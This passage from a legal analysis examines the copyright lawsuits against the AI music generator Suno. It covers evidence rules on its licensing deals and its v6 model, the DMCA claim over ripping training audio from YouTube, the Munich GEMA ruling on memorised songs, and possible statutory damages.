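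Suno might use v6 to counter the dilution argument. If a model trained without Universal's and Sony's recordings produces just as many competing songs, that many would presumably have reached the market anyway. The labels' recordings would then have caused only the effect the earlier models had beyond that of a licensed model. This could be one of Suno's better uses of v6, though it has not been reported as part of Suno's defence. The argument works only if v6 is independent of the earlier models, and it does not show that Suno could have launched a licensed model in 2023.

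In their complaint, the labels try to rule out one kind of defence based on later improvements, arguing that better safeguards would not change the fact that Suno infringed their recordings "the moment it copied them". They are right that later improvements don't affect whether the original copying was infringement. For the same reason, replacing the model does not make the copying unfair if it was fair in 2023.

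### Rule 408 and the licensing deals

Two Federal Rules of Evidence could limit what a jury hears about this. Parties usually raise objections under them shortly before trial, so how the rules would apply to Suno has to be inferred.

Rule 408 prevents either side from using a settlement to prove or disprove "the validity or amount of a disputed claim". It exists because companies would be reluctant to settle if a payment could be used as an admission of liability. The rule also covers a settlement with someone outside the case. Universal and Sony therefore could not argue to the jury that Suno's payment to Warner shows it knew it was liable, and Suno could not use a low payment to Warner to suggest that the remaining claims are worth little.

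The judge may admit a settlement for another purpose. The labels would say they were using the Warner deal only to show that a market for training licences exists. Suno would reply that this still serves the forbidden purpose of proving the labels' claim valid, because evidence of a market helps defeat fair use. Suno's objection is strong if the labels rely on the payment for past training. It is weaker if they rely on the licence for future models, though the two may be difficult to separate if Warner negotiated one price for both.

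The other deals are harder to exclude. BMG had not sued Suno, but it settled "prior use" of its music, so Suno could argue that there was a disputed claim and that Rule 408 applies. Believe announced no settlement of past use. Its agreement and the labels' licences with Klay look like ordinary business contracts, which the rule does not cover. Suno can probably keep out the most damaging inference from the Warner settlement, but it is unlikely to exclude all evidence of a licensing market.

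### Rule 407 and the new models

Rule 407 concerns measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. If a shop repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. Otherwise the shop might leave the step broken until the lawsuit ended. The rule also bars using such measures to prove "culpable conduct".

Suno could describe v6 as a repair of this kind, because training the earlier models on licensed music would have avoided most of the copying at issue. The labels could object that they do not need to prove fault to establish copyright infringement. That objection has some force on infringement itself. It is much weaker if the labels use v6 to show that Suno infringed wilfully, because wilfulness does depend on fault. A finding of wilfulness would allow higher statutory damages.

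The labels could still use v6 to contradict a witness, or to prove that a precaution was feasible if Suno disputes that. So Suno has some control over whether the jury hears about v6. If its witnesses testify that nobody could build a good music model from licensed recordings, the labels will almost certainly get to ask them about v6. Suno could prevent this by conceding that a licensed model was possible, but that would give the labels much of what they wanted to prove about whether Suno needed unlicensed recordings.

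The two rules matter less if Judge Saylor decides fair use without a trial. He should still disregard evidence a jury could not hear, but he will know about v6 because he is also handling the September 2026 case. Rule 407 cannot keep v6 out of that case, where the labels say the new models are part of the alleged wrongdoing. If he tried both cases together, he would have to tell the jury to consider v6 for some claims and ignore it for others.

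## Is downloading the music from YouTube a separate violation?

Universal and Sony also accuse Suno of obtaining the recordings illegally. They say Suno took them from YouTube by stream ripping, which means saving audio from a streaming service as a file. They argue that Suno had to bypass a technical lock to do this, and that bypassing it was unlawful even if the training was fair use.

### What Suno admitted

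During the 2024 case, the labels asked Suno how it had acquired its training data. Suno replied in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP, according to Judge Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026). In September 2025, the labels asked to add a circumvention claim, and Saylor allowed it on 18 August 2026.

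In its answer of 1 September, Suno formally admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP. Music Business Worldwide noted that the labels had named two tools in the paragraph Suno was answering, but Suno named only YT-DLP. Suno repeated the admission on 20 October in the September 2026 case, PayAuthors reports. A day later, the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno over 1,050 compositions, alleging stream ripping and citing Suno's answer, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026).

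The labels allege that "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings in the training data came from YouTube. Suno has not confirmed what share came from there, and it denies that the downloading was unlawful. Its earlier statement that it respected paywalls and passwords could still be true, because free YouTube videos have neither.

### How YouTube protects its files

According to the labels' *First Amended Complaint*, YouTube keeps two addresses for each video. Users can see the address of the page where the video plays, but not the address of the media file, which YouTube encrypts with an algorithm that changes periodically. The labels call this the "rolling cipher" and say it stops outside programs from downloading the file directly. YouTube lets paying subscribers save restricted copies, but not permanent ones. The labels say Suno used YT-DL and YT-DLP to get past the cipher.

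YouTube's terms of service also prohibit unauthorised downloading, but the labels allege that Suno bypassed YouTube's technical protections, which is a separate issue from breach of contract. Suno's own new terms forbid users to take songs from its service by "recording or stream ripping", which is awkward for Suno but doesn't affect the legal question.

### Locks on access and locks on copying

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It covers two kinds of lock. An access control, such as encryption on a film, lets people open a work only by an authorised process. A copy control lets them open the work but stops them from duplicating it. The law treats the two differently:

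| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the lock | Unlawful | Not prohibited |
| Supplying tools made to bypass it | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The Senate committee explained that copyright law had long forbidden infringing copies, so Congress did not need a new ban on bypassing copy controls. Someone who bypasses a copy control and makes an unlawful copy is already liable for infringement. If the copy is fair use, they have not broken copyright law.

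The labels accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's rolling cipher, not of supplying tools to others. If the cipher is only a copy control, their claim therefore fails even if Suno did what they allege. If it is an access control, they may have a claim that does not depend on whether the training was lawful.

### Does a free video have a lock on access?

Suno argues that YouTube's cipher controls copying rather than access, because anyone can play the videos for free. It says the labels are conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025).

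Suno relies on Lexmark v. Static Control (2004). Lexmark's printers checked that the toner cartridge was Lexmark's own, and the company claimed that this check controlled access to the printer's software. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

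The labels replied most fully in their parallel case against Udio, in UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2025). They pointed out that the statute covers a lock that "controls" access, not just one that prevents it. YouTube controls access by showing advertisements, enforcing age and regional limits, and reserving offline playback for subscribers. They added that one lock can restrict both access and copying, and that it makes no difference whether the person bypassing it wants to watch the work or copy it.

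Their best support comes from cases about DVDs. In Disney v. VidAngel (2017), film studios had encrypted their discs and given the keys only to licensed makers of disc players. VidAngel decrypted the discs with other software and argued that it could have played them lawfully on a licensed player. The Ninth Circuit held that permission to play a disc on a licensed player did not allow VidAngel to break the encryption with other software.

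### Why Judge Saylor allowed the claim

At this stage, Saylor had to assume that the labels' factual allegations were true and decide only whether they made a plausible claim. He found the DVD cases more relevant than Lexmark. On Suno's reasoning, he wrote, the encryption on a disc would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a free player with every disc. In his view, whether something is an access control depends on the process people ordinarily use to reach the work, not on the price.

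Saylor thought Lexmark did not apply because nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings except through YouTube's player. But the labels had not explained how the player works, and Saylor inferred that it must decrypt the hidden address before playing the file. If the evidence shows that the player reaches the file without going through the cipher, Suno's Lexmark argument becomes much stronger.

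Saylor also left open whether YT-DL and YT-DLP circumvent anything. Under section 1201, using an authorised process without permission is not circumvention. In I.M.S. v. Berkshire (2004), a company entered a website with a password issued to someone else, and the court held that it had bypassed the need for permission but not the site's technical protection. If YT-DLP reaches the files through YouTube's authorised process, Suno can compare itself to that company. The labels will say that Suno is more like VidAngel, which never had the decryption keys.

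Saylor wrote that the tools might also fall into "a gray area in between", so technical evidence could decide the claim. He has no guidance on how to interpret the provision from the Supreme Court or the First Circuit, the appeals court above him.

Two days after this order, the judge relied on it to let the independent musicians in Justice v. Suno pursue a similar claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*.

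### Do the labels have standing?

Suno also argues that the labels are not entitled to bring this claim. Article III of the US Constitution requires a plaintiff to have suffered a real injury caused by the defendant, and section 1203 allows only a "person injured" by circumvention to sue. Suno says that one or more of the labels fail the constitutional test and that none meets the statutory one. Its answer gave no reasons, but it will probably argue that YouTube built the lock and that any harm to the labels came from the copying rather than the bypassing.

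The labels do not appear to have replied yet, and federal procedure does not normally require them to answer defences listed this way. Their brief in the Udio case suggests two arguments they could make. The first is that YouTube shares advertising revenue with them, which depends on people listening through its player, and a ripped file plays without advertisements. The second is that the statute defines circumvention as bypassing a lock without the authority of "the copyright owner", so it would be odd if copyright owners could never sue because another company had built the lock.

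The lost advertising revenue from one download is tiny, but the Constitution does not require a large injury, so Suno's objection seems more likely to narrow the claim than to end it. The labels may have to show which of their recordings Suno took from YouTube, and they cannot do that with the fingerprint matches.

### The Udio ruling and other cases

Udio has also admitted using YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training*. Two weeks before that admission, on 15 April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss Sony's circumvention claim against the company. He found the claim plausible but said he could not classify the cipher without more evidence about how it works (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). He left Udio free to raise its arguments again later.

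The next day the labels' lawyer sent this ruling to Judge Saylor. Trehan's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) says Hellerstein "rejected" Udio's attempt to distinguish YouTube from DVDs, which overstates the ruling because Hellerstein left the distinction undecided. In August, Saylor went further than Hellerstein and explained why the DVD cases could apply.

In May, Hellerstein allowed a similar claim by independent musicians, over Spotify as well as YouTube, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). In Cordova v. Huneault, a dispute between two YouTube creators, a magistrate judge in California also treated the cipher as an access control even though the videos were free to watch, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA*. A Munich court has found that Suno itself circumvented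 the cipher, though the judgment is not final, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

The first US appeal ruling on the question may come in Yout v. RIAA. Yout, a stream-ripping service, sued the RIAA, the record labels' trade body, in 2020 to establish that its service was legal, and lost in 2022. Yout argues that videos anyone can watch in a browser have no restriction on access. The RIAA replies that Yout confuses the right to watch a stream with the right to download the file (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*).

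Suno and Udio weighed in on Yout's appeal in October 2025, telling the Second Circuit that the lower court had failed to distinguish properly between access and copying. Yout responded that the AI companies "have it precisely right", Complete Music Update (2025) reported. The appeal was still pending in spring 2026, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*, and there appears to be no decision yet. A ruling would bind Hellerstein in New York but not Saylor, though Saylor would surely consider it.

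### Can fair use excuse circumvention?

Fair use probably does not excuse circumvention, though the First Circuit has not decided the question. Section 1201 preserves defences "to copyright infringement, including fair use". The labels argue that circumvention is a separate wrong, so that provision protects Suno only against their infringement claims. In Universal v. Corley (2001), which concerned DVD-decryption software, the Second Circuit similarly said that fair use does not guarantee access to a work by the user's "preferred technique".

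Congress wrote several exemptions into the statute for legitimate reasons to bypass access controls, and the Library of Congress can grant more every three years. One covers adding captions to films for students with disabilities. Others cover text and data mining, but only by academic researchers working with films and books, not by companies training commercial music generators.

Suno's lawyers called the labels' claim "a gambit to try to evade application of the fair use doctrine". They have a point about the consequences, because if encryption on a free stream counts as an access control, a platform can make it unlawful to obtain a copy even for a purpose that copyright law allows.

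The Federal Circuit acted on a similar concern in Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), a case about garage door openers, when it held that section 1201 covers only circumvention with a reasonable connection to the rights that copyright protects. Suno could use that ruling to argue that bypassing a lock for fair use is lawful. But the Ninth Circuit declined to follow it in MDY v. Blizzard (2010). Suno's conduct is also much closer to the core of copyright than opening a garage door, because Suno made copies.

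The labels respond that Suno could have avoided the problem by buying the recordings. The dispute would then have been only about fair use. Instead, Suno could win on fair use and still have to defend the circumvention claim, for which the labels seek up to $2,500 per act.

### Why the source mattered in Bartz v. Anthropic

The labels first tried to add this claim a few weeks after Anthropic settled with book authors, and Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* (2025) linked the two events. Judge Alsup had excused Anthropic's training but not its pirated library, so Universal and Sony would have a stronger case if they could show that Suno also started with pirated copies, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026).

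The comparison with Anthropic is strongest for files that Suno stored but did not train on. The labels allege in their complaint that only "a portion" of what Suno collected became training data. If Suno kept the rest as a general collection, the labels can argue that the training does not excuse those copies, much as Judge Alsup held about Anthropic's library.

The Anthropic case differs from Suno's in important ways, however. The authors sued Anthropic for infringement and did not need section 1201. The pirate libraries also had no right to offer the books, whereas the labels themselves put their music on YouTube, so Suno can argue that it used an unauthorised method but not an illegal source. In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria was less troubled by pirated copies and considered Meta's downloads in light of their purpose of training.

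If the cipher turns out to be only a copy control, the stream ripping would not be a separate violation, but the labels could still ask Saylor to weigh it against Suno's fair use defence.

### Why new training data does not help

Each act of circumvention is complete when someone bypasses the lock, so the labels do not need to prove that Suno later trained a model on the file, that the model still exists, or that any generated song resembles the recording. Training v6 on licensed music therefore does not undo any circumvention committed for an earlier model, and neither does deleting the file.

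A later licence does not by itself excuse Suno for bypassing YouTube's lock, because Suno needed the copyright owner's authority at the time. A rightsholder can give up the claim in a settlement, as Warner presumably did, but Universal and Sony have not done so.

The new data could affect what the court orders Suno to do. The labels want an injunction against further circumvention. If Suno has stopped taking music from YouTube, it can argue that an injunction is no longer needed.

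The time limit on copyright claims may help Suno more than v6 does. Claims generally expire after three years, and Suno has pleaded that the labels are too late to seek some remedies. It must have downloaded some of the music before its beta version came out in July 2023. But many courts count the three years from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the violation, and Suno did not tell the labels about the downloads until May 2025.

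## What do songwriters, performers and courts outside the United States claim?

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court held that Suno had infringed the copyright in six songs by training models on them, keeping those models on German servers and letting the models generate new versions of the songs. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, brought the case over compositions, which the lawsuits by Universal's and Sony's record labels do not cover. No US court has ruled on whether Suno trained its models lawfully.

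### The six songs in GEMA v. Suno

GEMA sued Suno in January 2025 after Suno did not respond to repeated requests to license the songs, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. GEMA based the case on "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that the dispute was about melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, not lyrics. The case covered only Suno's v3.5 and v4 models.

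GEMA's staff and lawyers gave the models each song's original lyrics and title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s", but no musical instructions. They entered the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos", according to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026). They then gave the court the one output for each song that showed the copying most clearly.

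Universal and Sony had run similar tests, but a familiar melody was weak evidence for them because a model could have learned it from somebody else's recording. GEMA does not have this problem, since every recording of a song contains the composition. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs, and said it had taken them all from YouTube between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024.

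### What the court found about training and outputs

The German court applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States. It held that Suno had made copies when it downloaded the songs, converted the files and backed them up. It rejected fair use mainly because the trained models produced recognisable versions of the songs, whereas the judges who ruled for Anthropic and Meta had seen no such outputs. Judge Saylor does not have to follow its reading of US law. Even if he found it persuasive, it would be of limited use to Universal and Sony, because they do not claim in the 2024 case that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings.

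German courts rarely rule on copying that happened entirely in another country. This court relied on a German statute that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), another law firm's analysis, objects that the provision was meant for infringers who travelled around Germany, such as concert organisers. If an appeal court agrees, GEMA will lose its claim over the US training but could keep its claims over what happened in Germany.

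The court held Suno, not its users, responsible for the outputs. A user who supplies lyrics and a genre does not determine the melody, because the same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance song. Freshfields' lawyers find this less convincing when a user enters a famous song's entire lyrics dozens of times, apparently hoping to reproduce the song.

The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available on demand, because someone who may need 176 prompts to get a song cannot get it whenever they want. This made little practical difference, since the court found that Suno had infringed a broader right to communicate the songs to the public.

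Suno also relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. The court accepted that this exception can cover copies made to prepare training data, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in a finished model, because they serve no further analysis. The exception also requires lawful access, which the court said Suno lacked because it had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher.

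The judges added that if developers cannot prevent models from memorising works, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all. If higher courts accept this reasoning, it will affect many AI companies besides Suno.

### Do the weights contain the songs?

The court concluded that Suno's models had memorised the six songs. Suno had trained on the songs, and its models later produced recognisable versions of them. The prompts had not supplied the melodies, and the outputs were too long and complex to match by chance.

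The court then had to decide whether a memorised song is a copy. Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive, directly or with a device. An MP3 file counts as a copy even though it leaves out part of the sound. The court saw no reason to treat a melody differently because it was spread across a model's weights. Suno's provider kept the models on servers in Germany to give German users faster responses, so German law applied to the copies.

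Suno argued that its weights were far too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court answered that it had to decide about only six songs. This is a good answer because a model can memorise a few songs that recur often in its data while learning only general patterns from the rest. Suno itself told the court that its data could contain several versions of the same work, which would strengthen the link between a song's lyrics and its melody.

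The court also cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study in which Roh and colleagues gave Suno nonsense lyrics that imitated the sounds and rhymes of a real song's words. The model still produced music closely resembling the original. A filter that blocks exact lyrics would not stop this.

Freshfields' lawyers doubt that GEMA's test proves memorisation, because up to 176 identical prompts gave different results. But even a low success rate can be strong evidence. Suno generates two songs per prompt, so 176 prompts produce 352 songs. Suppose a tune has 20 notes and three notes are plausible at each step. A model choosing at random would get the whole tune right with probability

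(1/3)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 3.5 billion

If the model had learned the tune well enough to choose each note correctly 75% of the time, the probability would be

0.75²⁰ ≈ 1 in 315

A model that had learned the tune imperfectly would therefore be expected to produce roughly one match in 352 songs. A chance match is more likely than one in billions, because real melodies are less random than this and the court required only a recognisable resemblance, but chance is still a poor explanation for six songs.

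It is harder to say whether a tune that a model produces once in several hundred attempts is stored in the model or is just one of many things it can generate. The court treated this as a legal question and refused Suno's request for an independent technical expert. It reasoned that the neural networks always calculate the same probabilities from the same input, and that randomness enters only when the system picks from them. Freshfields' lawyers think this needed more technical analysis. GEMA also said its other attempts had produced infringing songs but did not submit them, so the evidence was incomplete.

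The court also described v3.5 and v4 as combining a transformer, which predicts a song piece by piece, with a diffusion model. Shulman had presented this piece-by-piece prediction, called autoregression, as an alternative to diffusion, but these two models evidently used both.

### Why courts in Munich and London disagree

The same Munich chamber had ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. That case concerned the lyrics of nine songs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The law firm CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the judges held that OpenAI was not allowed to store the lyrics in its language models or reproduce them in its outputs. The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*.

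Memorisation is easier to prove for lyrics than for music, because anyone can compare two texts word by word. In the Suno case, the judges had to compare melodies and harmonies by listening and reading transcriptions. They again refused to appoint an expert, this time because they considered themselves average listeners.

The High Court in London, by contrast, found in November 2025 that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion do not store copies of its training images, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The judge in that case, Getty Images v. Stability AI, had heard technical experts at length, which Freshfields' lawyers think may make her finding more persuasive to other courts. Part of Getty's case failed on jurisdiction, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), so unlike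 the Munich court, she did not rule on training abroad.

Both courts could be right about the facts. One model may have memorised six very popular songs while another has not memorised a photo agency's pictures, and the Munich judges wrote that not all models memorise their training data. The disagreement is harder to resolve if a model can recreate a work but nobody can show where it is stored. The Munich judges infer a copy from the output, but a court following the London approach may want evidence from inside the model.

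OpenAI has appealed against the Munich court's ruling in its case. In that case, the court mentioned C-250/25, a Hungarian case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that raises related questions. The CJEU's reading of EU law binds German judges but not English ones. Suno asked the Munich judges to send the CJEU questions about its own case, but they declined.

The Munich court did not decide whether model weights count as copies under US law, and did not need to, because it had already found copies in Suno's downloads and backups. Judge Saylor could avoid the question for the same reason if Universal and Sony prove that Suno copied their recordings during training.

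### What Suno has to do in Germany

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States and to stop storing them in models in Germany. Suno must also stop offering such models there and stop distributing the generated versions. Each breach is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention. Suno must tell GEMA how much it used the songs and what it earned from them.

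The court held Suno liable for damages over "Atemlos", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", but did not set an amount. For "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", GEMA asked only for an injunction. Two of the three co-writers had authorised GEMA to seek one, but the third had not signed an agreement with it about AI.

Suno said the ruling mischaracterised its technology and US law, and that it was considering an appeal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. On 7 September, Freshfields' lawyers still expected an appeal. German procedure normally allows one month to appeal after the full judgment is delivered, so Suno has probably decided by now. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce any of the injunction's four parts if it puts up €150,000 as security for each part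 it enforces.

The ruling may also have encouraged Suno to seek licences, as Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* suggested it would. BMG announced its deal with Suno 12 days later, although the two companies had very probably been negotiating for some time.

Retiring v3.5 and v4 did not end the injunction. Suno had already told the court that it no longer kept any weights in Germany. The judges disregarded this because Suno raised it too late, and said it would not have been enough anyway. Under German law, a company that has infringed a copyright normally has to promise to pay a penalty if it does so again before a court will treat the risk of repetition as over. The judges also rejected Suno's argument that the training had ended, because Suno had not ruled out starting it again.

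The order refers to v3.5 and v4, but German courts generally apply injunctions to later conduct that is the same in substance. So if v6 generated a recognisable "Rasputin", GEMA could argue that Suno had breached the order, whatever data it trained v6 on.

### Why a recording licence does not cover the song

"Forever Young" shows how Suno could license a recording and still lack permission to copy the composition. The German band Alphaville recorded the song for Warner, so Warner may have supplied that recording for v6. But the Munich court has ordered Suno not to copy the composition for training without GEMA's consent, and Warner's permission to use the recording would not satisfy that order.

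Sony owns Boney M.'s original recordings of "Rasputin" and "Daddy Cool", so they should not be in the v6 data if Brody's account is correct. But a cover by a Warner artist would contain the same compositions, and training on it would copy them.

A licence from a publisher may not be enough in Germany either. The writers and publishers who signed GEMA's supplementary agreements gave it the exclusive right to license their songs for use in AI systems, including training. Suno would presumably need GEMA's permission to use those songs, even if it already had a contract with their publisher. The court pointed out that Suno could avoid the injunction by buying a licence from GEMA.

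When a song has several owners, a licence from one of them may not cover the whole song. In the United States, a co-owner can normally grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, but must share the income with them. Suno could therefore argue that a licence from BMG covers the whole of "Johnny B. Goode", even though Music Services owns part of it. But publishers commonly license only their own share, and BMG may have done the same. German law generally requires co-authors to act together. In Munich, Suno cited that rule to argue that GEMA could not sue over "Forever Young" because only two of its three writers had agreed, but the court held that co-authors can seek an injunction separately.

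Once a song has been released in the United States, a band can record and sell its own version without asking the publisher, for a fee set under the copyright statute. This licence for cover versions allows distributing recordings of the song to the public, not training a model on it.

### Collecting societies in Denmark and Canada

Koda, the Danish collecting society for composers, songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in November 2025. Suno's newest model was then v5, so the suit originally challenged the models before v6. Like GEMA, Koda represents compositions, so neither the recording licences nor v6's new training data settles its claim.

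The Munich ruling may help Koda, because Danish and German copyright law must both follow the same EU directives. But a Danish court can disagree with the ruling, and Koda cannot use the German statute that allowed GEMA to sue over training in the United States. Koda will therefore probably have an easier case if it can show infringement in Denmark, through outputs or models kept on Danish servers. The Danish court does not appear to have issued a judgment yet.

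SOCAN, the Canadian society for songwriters, composers and publishers, sued Suno in the Federal Court of Canada on 2 September 2026, a week before v6 came out. Its claim is about performing rights, which cover playing or streaming a song to the public (Gheciu, 2026, *SOCAN sues Suno, alleges AI company copies Canadian music without paying creators*). SOCAN says Suno infringed these rights by generating and streaming songs that replicate its members' work, including Nickelback's "Photograph". The case appears to be at an early stage.

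SOCAN lists 150 such outputs and says anyone can find songs like them on Suno's public "Explore" page. SOCAN's *Innovation Must Respect Human Creativity* offers several examples for comparison, including outputs resembling Avril Lavigne's "Sk8er Boi" and Tom Cochrane's "Life Is a Highway". Suno objected in GEMA's case that GEMA had deliberately provoked the outputs. SOCAN avoids that objection if ordinary users made these songs, but Suno may still argue that the users who made and published them are responsible.

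SOCAN also says that Suno trained on virtually all readily accessible online music. To win on performing rights, SOCAN has to show that Suno streamed its members' songs to the public in Canada without permission. It does not have to prove the training claim or show that the model's weights contain the songs.

New training data gives Suno little help against SOCAN. Suno let users keep and share the songs they made with the earlier models, so it could still be streaming those songs after switching the models off. It would have to remove them or get a licence to perform them. The record labels cannot grant that licence for the compositions, and a publisher such as Warner Chappell may not be able to either, because Canadian songwriters and publishers usually have SOCAN manage their performing rights.

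### Publishers and independent musicians in the United States

Round Hill Music, an American music publisher, sued Suno and Bright Data on 17 August 2026. Bright Data sells tools and services for collecting information from websites, so suing it suggests that Round Hill, like Reservoir two months later, objects to how Suno obtained the music as well as to the training.

Unlike a label, Round Hill can object to a generated song merely because it reuses a melody or lyrics. Round Hill filed its complaint before v6 came out, so the complaint can only have been about earlier models. But if Suno trained v6 on a Warner recording of a Round Hill song without a licence for the composition, Round Hill could have a new claim over v6. The same goes for any publisher that has not licensed Suno, including Universal's and Sony's publishing companies.

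Independent musicians often own both the recording and the composition, so they can claim for both. In Justice v. Suno, some have asked to represent others in a class action. A judge has to approve this first, and approval may be hard to get because each musician's ownership could need separate proof.

The book authors' case against Anthropic shows that a class action over training data is possible. The court approved a settlement on 20 July 2026 covering about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, according to SKW Schwarz. Audio fingerprints could identify musicians' recordings in Suno's data, but US copyright owners generally have to register their works before they can sue, and many musicians who release their own songs have probably never registered theirs. Musicians who add their songs to Suno's licensed data through Believe or TuneCore probably keep any claims they have over the earlier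 models.

### Names and likenesses

On 1 September 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action over the use of artists' names and likenesses. US state law gives people a right of publicity, which lets them control the commercial use of their identity.

A performer can have a claim over an imitation of her voice even when the composition is licensed and nobody has copied her recording. In Midler v. Ford (1988), which did not involve AI, Ford had permission to use a song that Bette Midler had recorded, but not to use her voice. Its advertising agency hired another singer to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit held that Midler could sue, because deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product can misuse her identity.

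Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so Suno would need a different defence to a publicity claim. It could rely on free speech or argue that federal copyright law overrides state law. The second argument has some force if the artists object only to songs in their style, because Congress chose to let people imitate recordings. That argument is weaker if they can show that Suno used their names to attract customers.

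Isbell's suit came eight days before v6, but a claim over names and likenesses could extend to any model that Suno markets or operates in the same way. Licensed training data would not by itself prevent such a claim, since Suno could use a singer's name without training on any of their recordings. Warner's opt-in for names and voices does not cover Isbell, who releases his albums through his own label, Southeastern Records.

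Suno's filters are more relevant to these claims than its choice of training data. Suno told the Munich court that it restricts the use of artists' names, producer tags and lyrics in prompts. GEMA replied that these measures were not in place when it sued in January 2025. Even if the filters work well now, they do not resolve claims over songs that users made before Suno introduced them.

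## How much could Suno owe, and what does retiring the models change?

If Universal and Sony win, they can claim either their actual losses plus the profits Suno made from the infringement, or statutory damages. Statutory damages are a sum for each infringed work, within limits set by the copyright statute, and the labels can claim them without proving any loss. The labels can wait until just before final judgment to choose.

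A share of profits would probably be worth much less. Suppose Suno trained on 30 million recordings and each contributed equally to its annual revenue of about $300 million. The 60,202 recordings in the September 2026 case would account for 0.2% of that revenue, or about $600,000 a year, before Suno deducted its costs. Statutory damages are the labels' obvious choice, even though the labels would argue that hits contributed far more than the average recording, and Suno would have to prove how much of its revenue came from other things.

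### The range for each recording

Statutory damages normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The statute allows one award per work for "all infringements involved in the action", so a recording that Suno used for v3, v4 and v5 counts once. A finding that v6 also infringed that recording would not add a second award in the same case.

For circumvention, the range is $200 to $2,500 per act. The table assumes one act per recording.

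| | 560 recordings (2024 case) | 60,202 recordings (September 2026 case) |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement, minimum ($750) | $420,000 | $45 million |
| Infringement, maximum if not wilful ($30,000) | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| Infringement, maximum if wilful ($150,000) | $84 million | $9.03 billion |
| Circumvention, minimum ($200) | $112,000 | $12 million |
| Circumvention, maximum ($2,500) | $1.4 million | $150 million |

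Counting one act per recording could make the total too high or too low. Suno may have downloaded the same recording several times, which would raise the count, or taken some of the listed recordings from elsewhere, which would lower it. Suno could also argue that an automated run of thousands of downloads is a single act. But many courts do not require a registered copyright for a circumvention claim, so the labels could in principle claim for many recordings they left off their lists. A million acts would cost Suno at least $200 million.

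PayAuthors reports that Suno has also pleaded innocent infringement. An infringer that proves it had no reason to believe it was infringing may owe as little as $200 per work. Suno would have difficulty proving that, since it knew it was copying commercial recordings and had no licences.

### Why $9 billion is only a ceiling

*Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) put the possible total damages in the September 2026 case at up to $9 billion. To get that much, the labels would have to defeat the fair use defence, prove their claim to every recording, show that Suno infringed all of them wilfully, and persuade a jury to award the maximum for each one.

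Sums like this come from multiplying the number of works by an amount per work, so they are little evidence of how strong a case is. Music publishers sought over $3 billion from Anthropic for more than 20,000 works, according to Fortune (2026), or about $150,000 per work. A judge dismissed their claims in November.

Some of the 60,202 recordings may not qualify for statutory damages. The owner generally has to register a work before the infringement begins, or within three months of publishing it. If Suno first copied a 2022 recording in 2023 and the label registered it in 2024, the label could claim only its actual losses and Suno's profits from the infringement. Courts generally apply this rule even if the copying continues after registration. Suno has pleaded that some registrations are invalid. But the labels chose the recordings partly for their paperwork, so probably only a minority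 will be ineligible.

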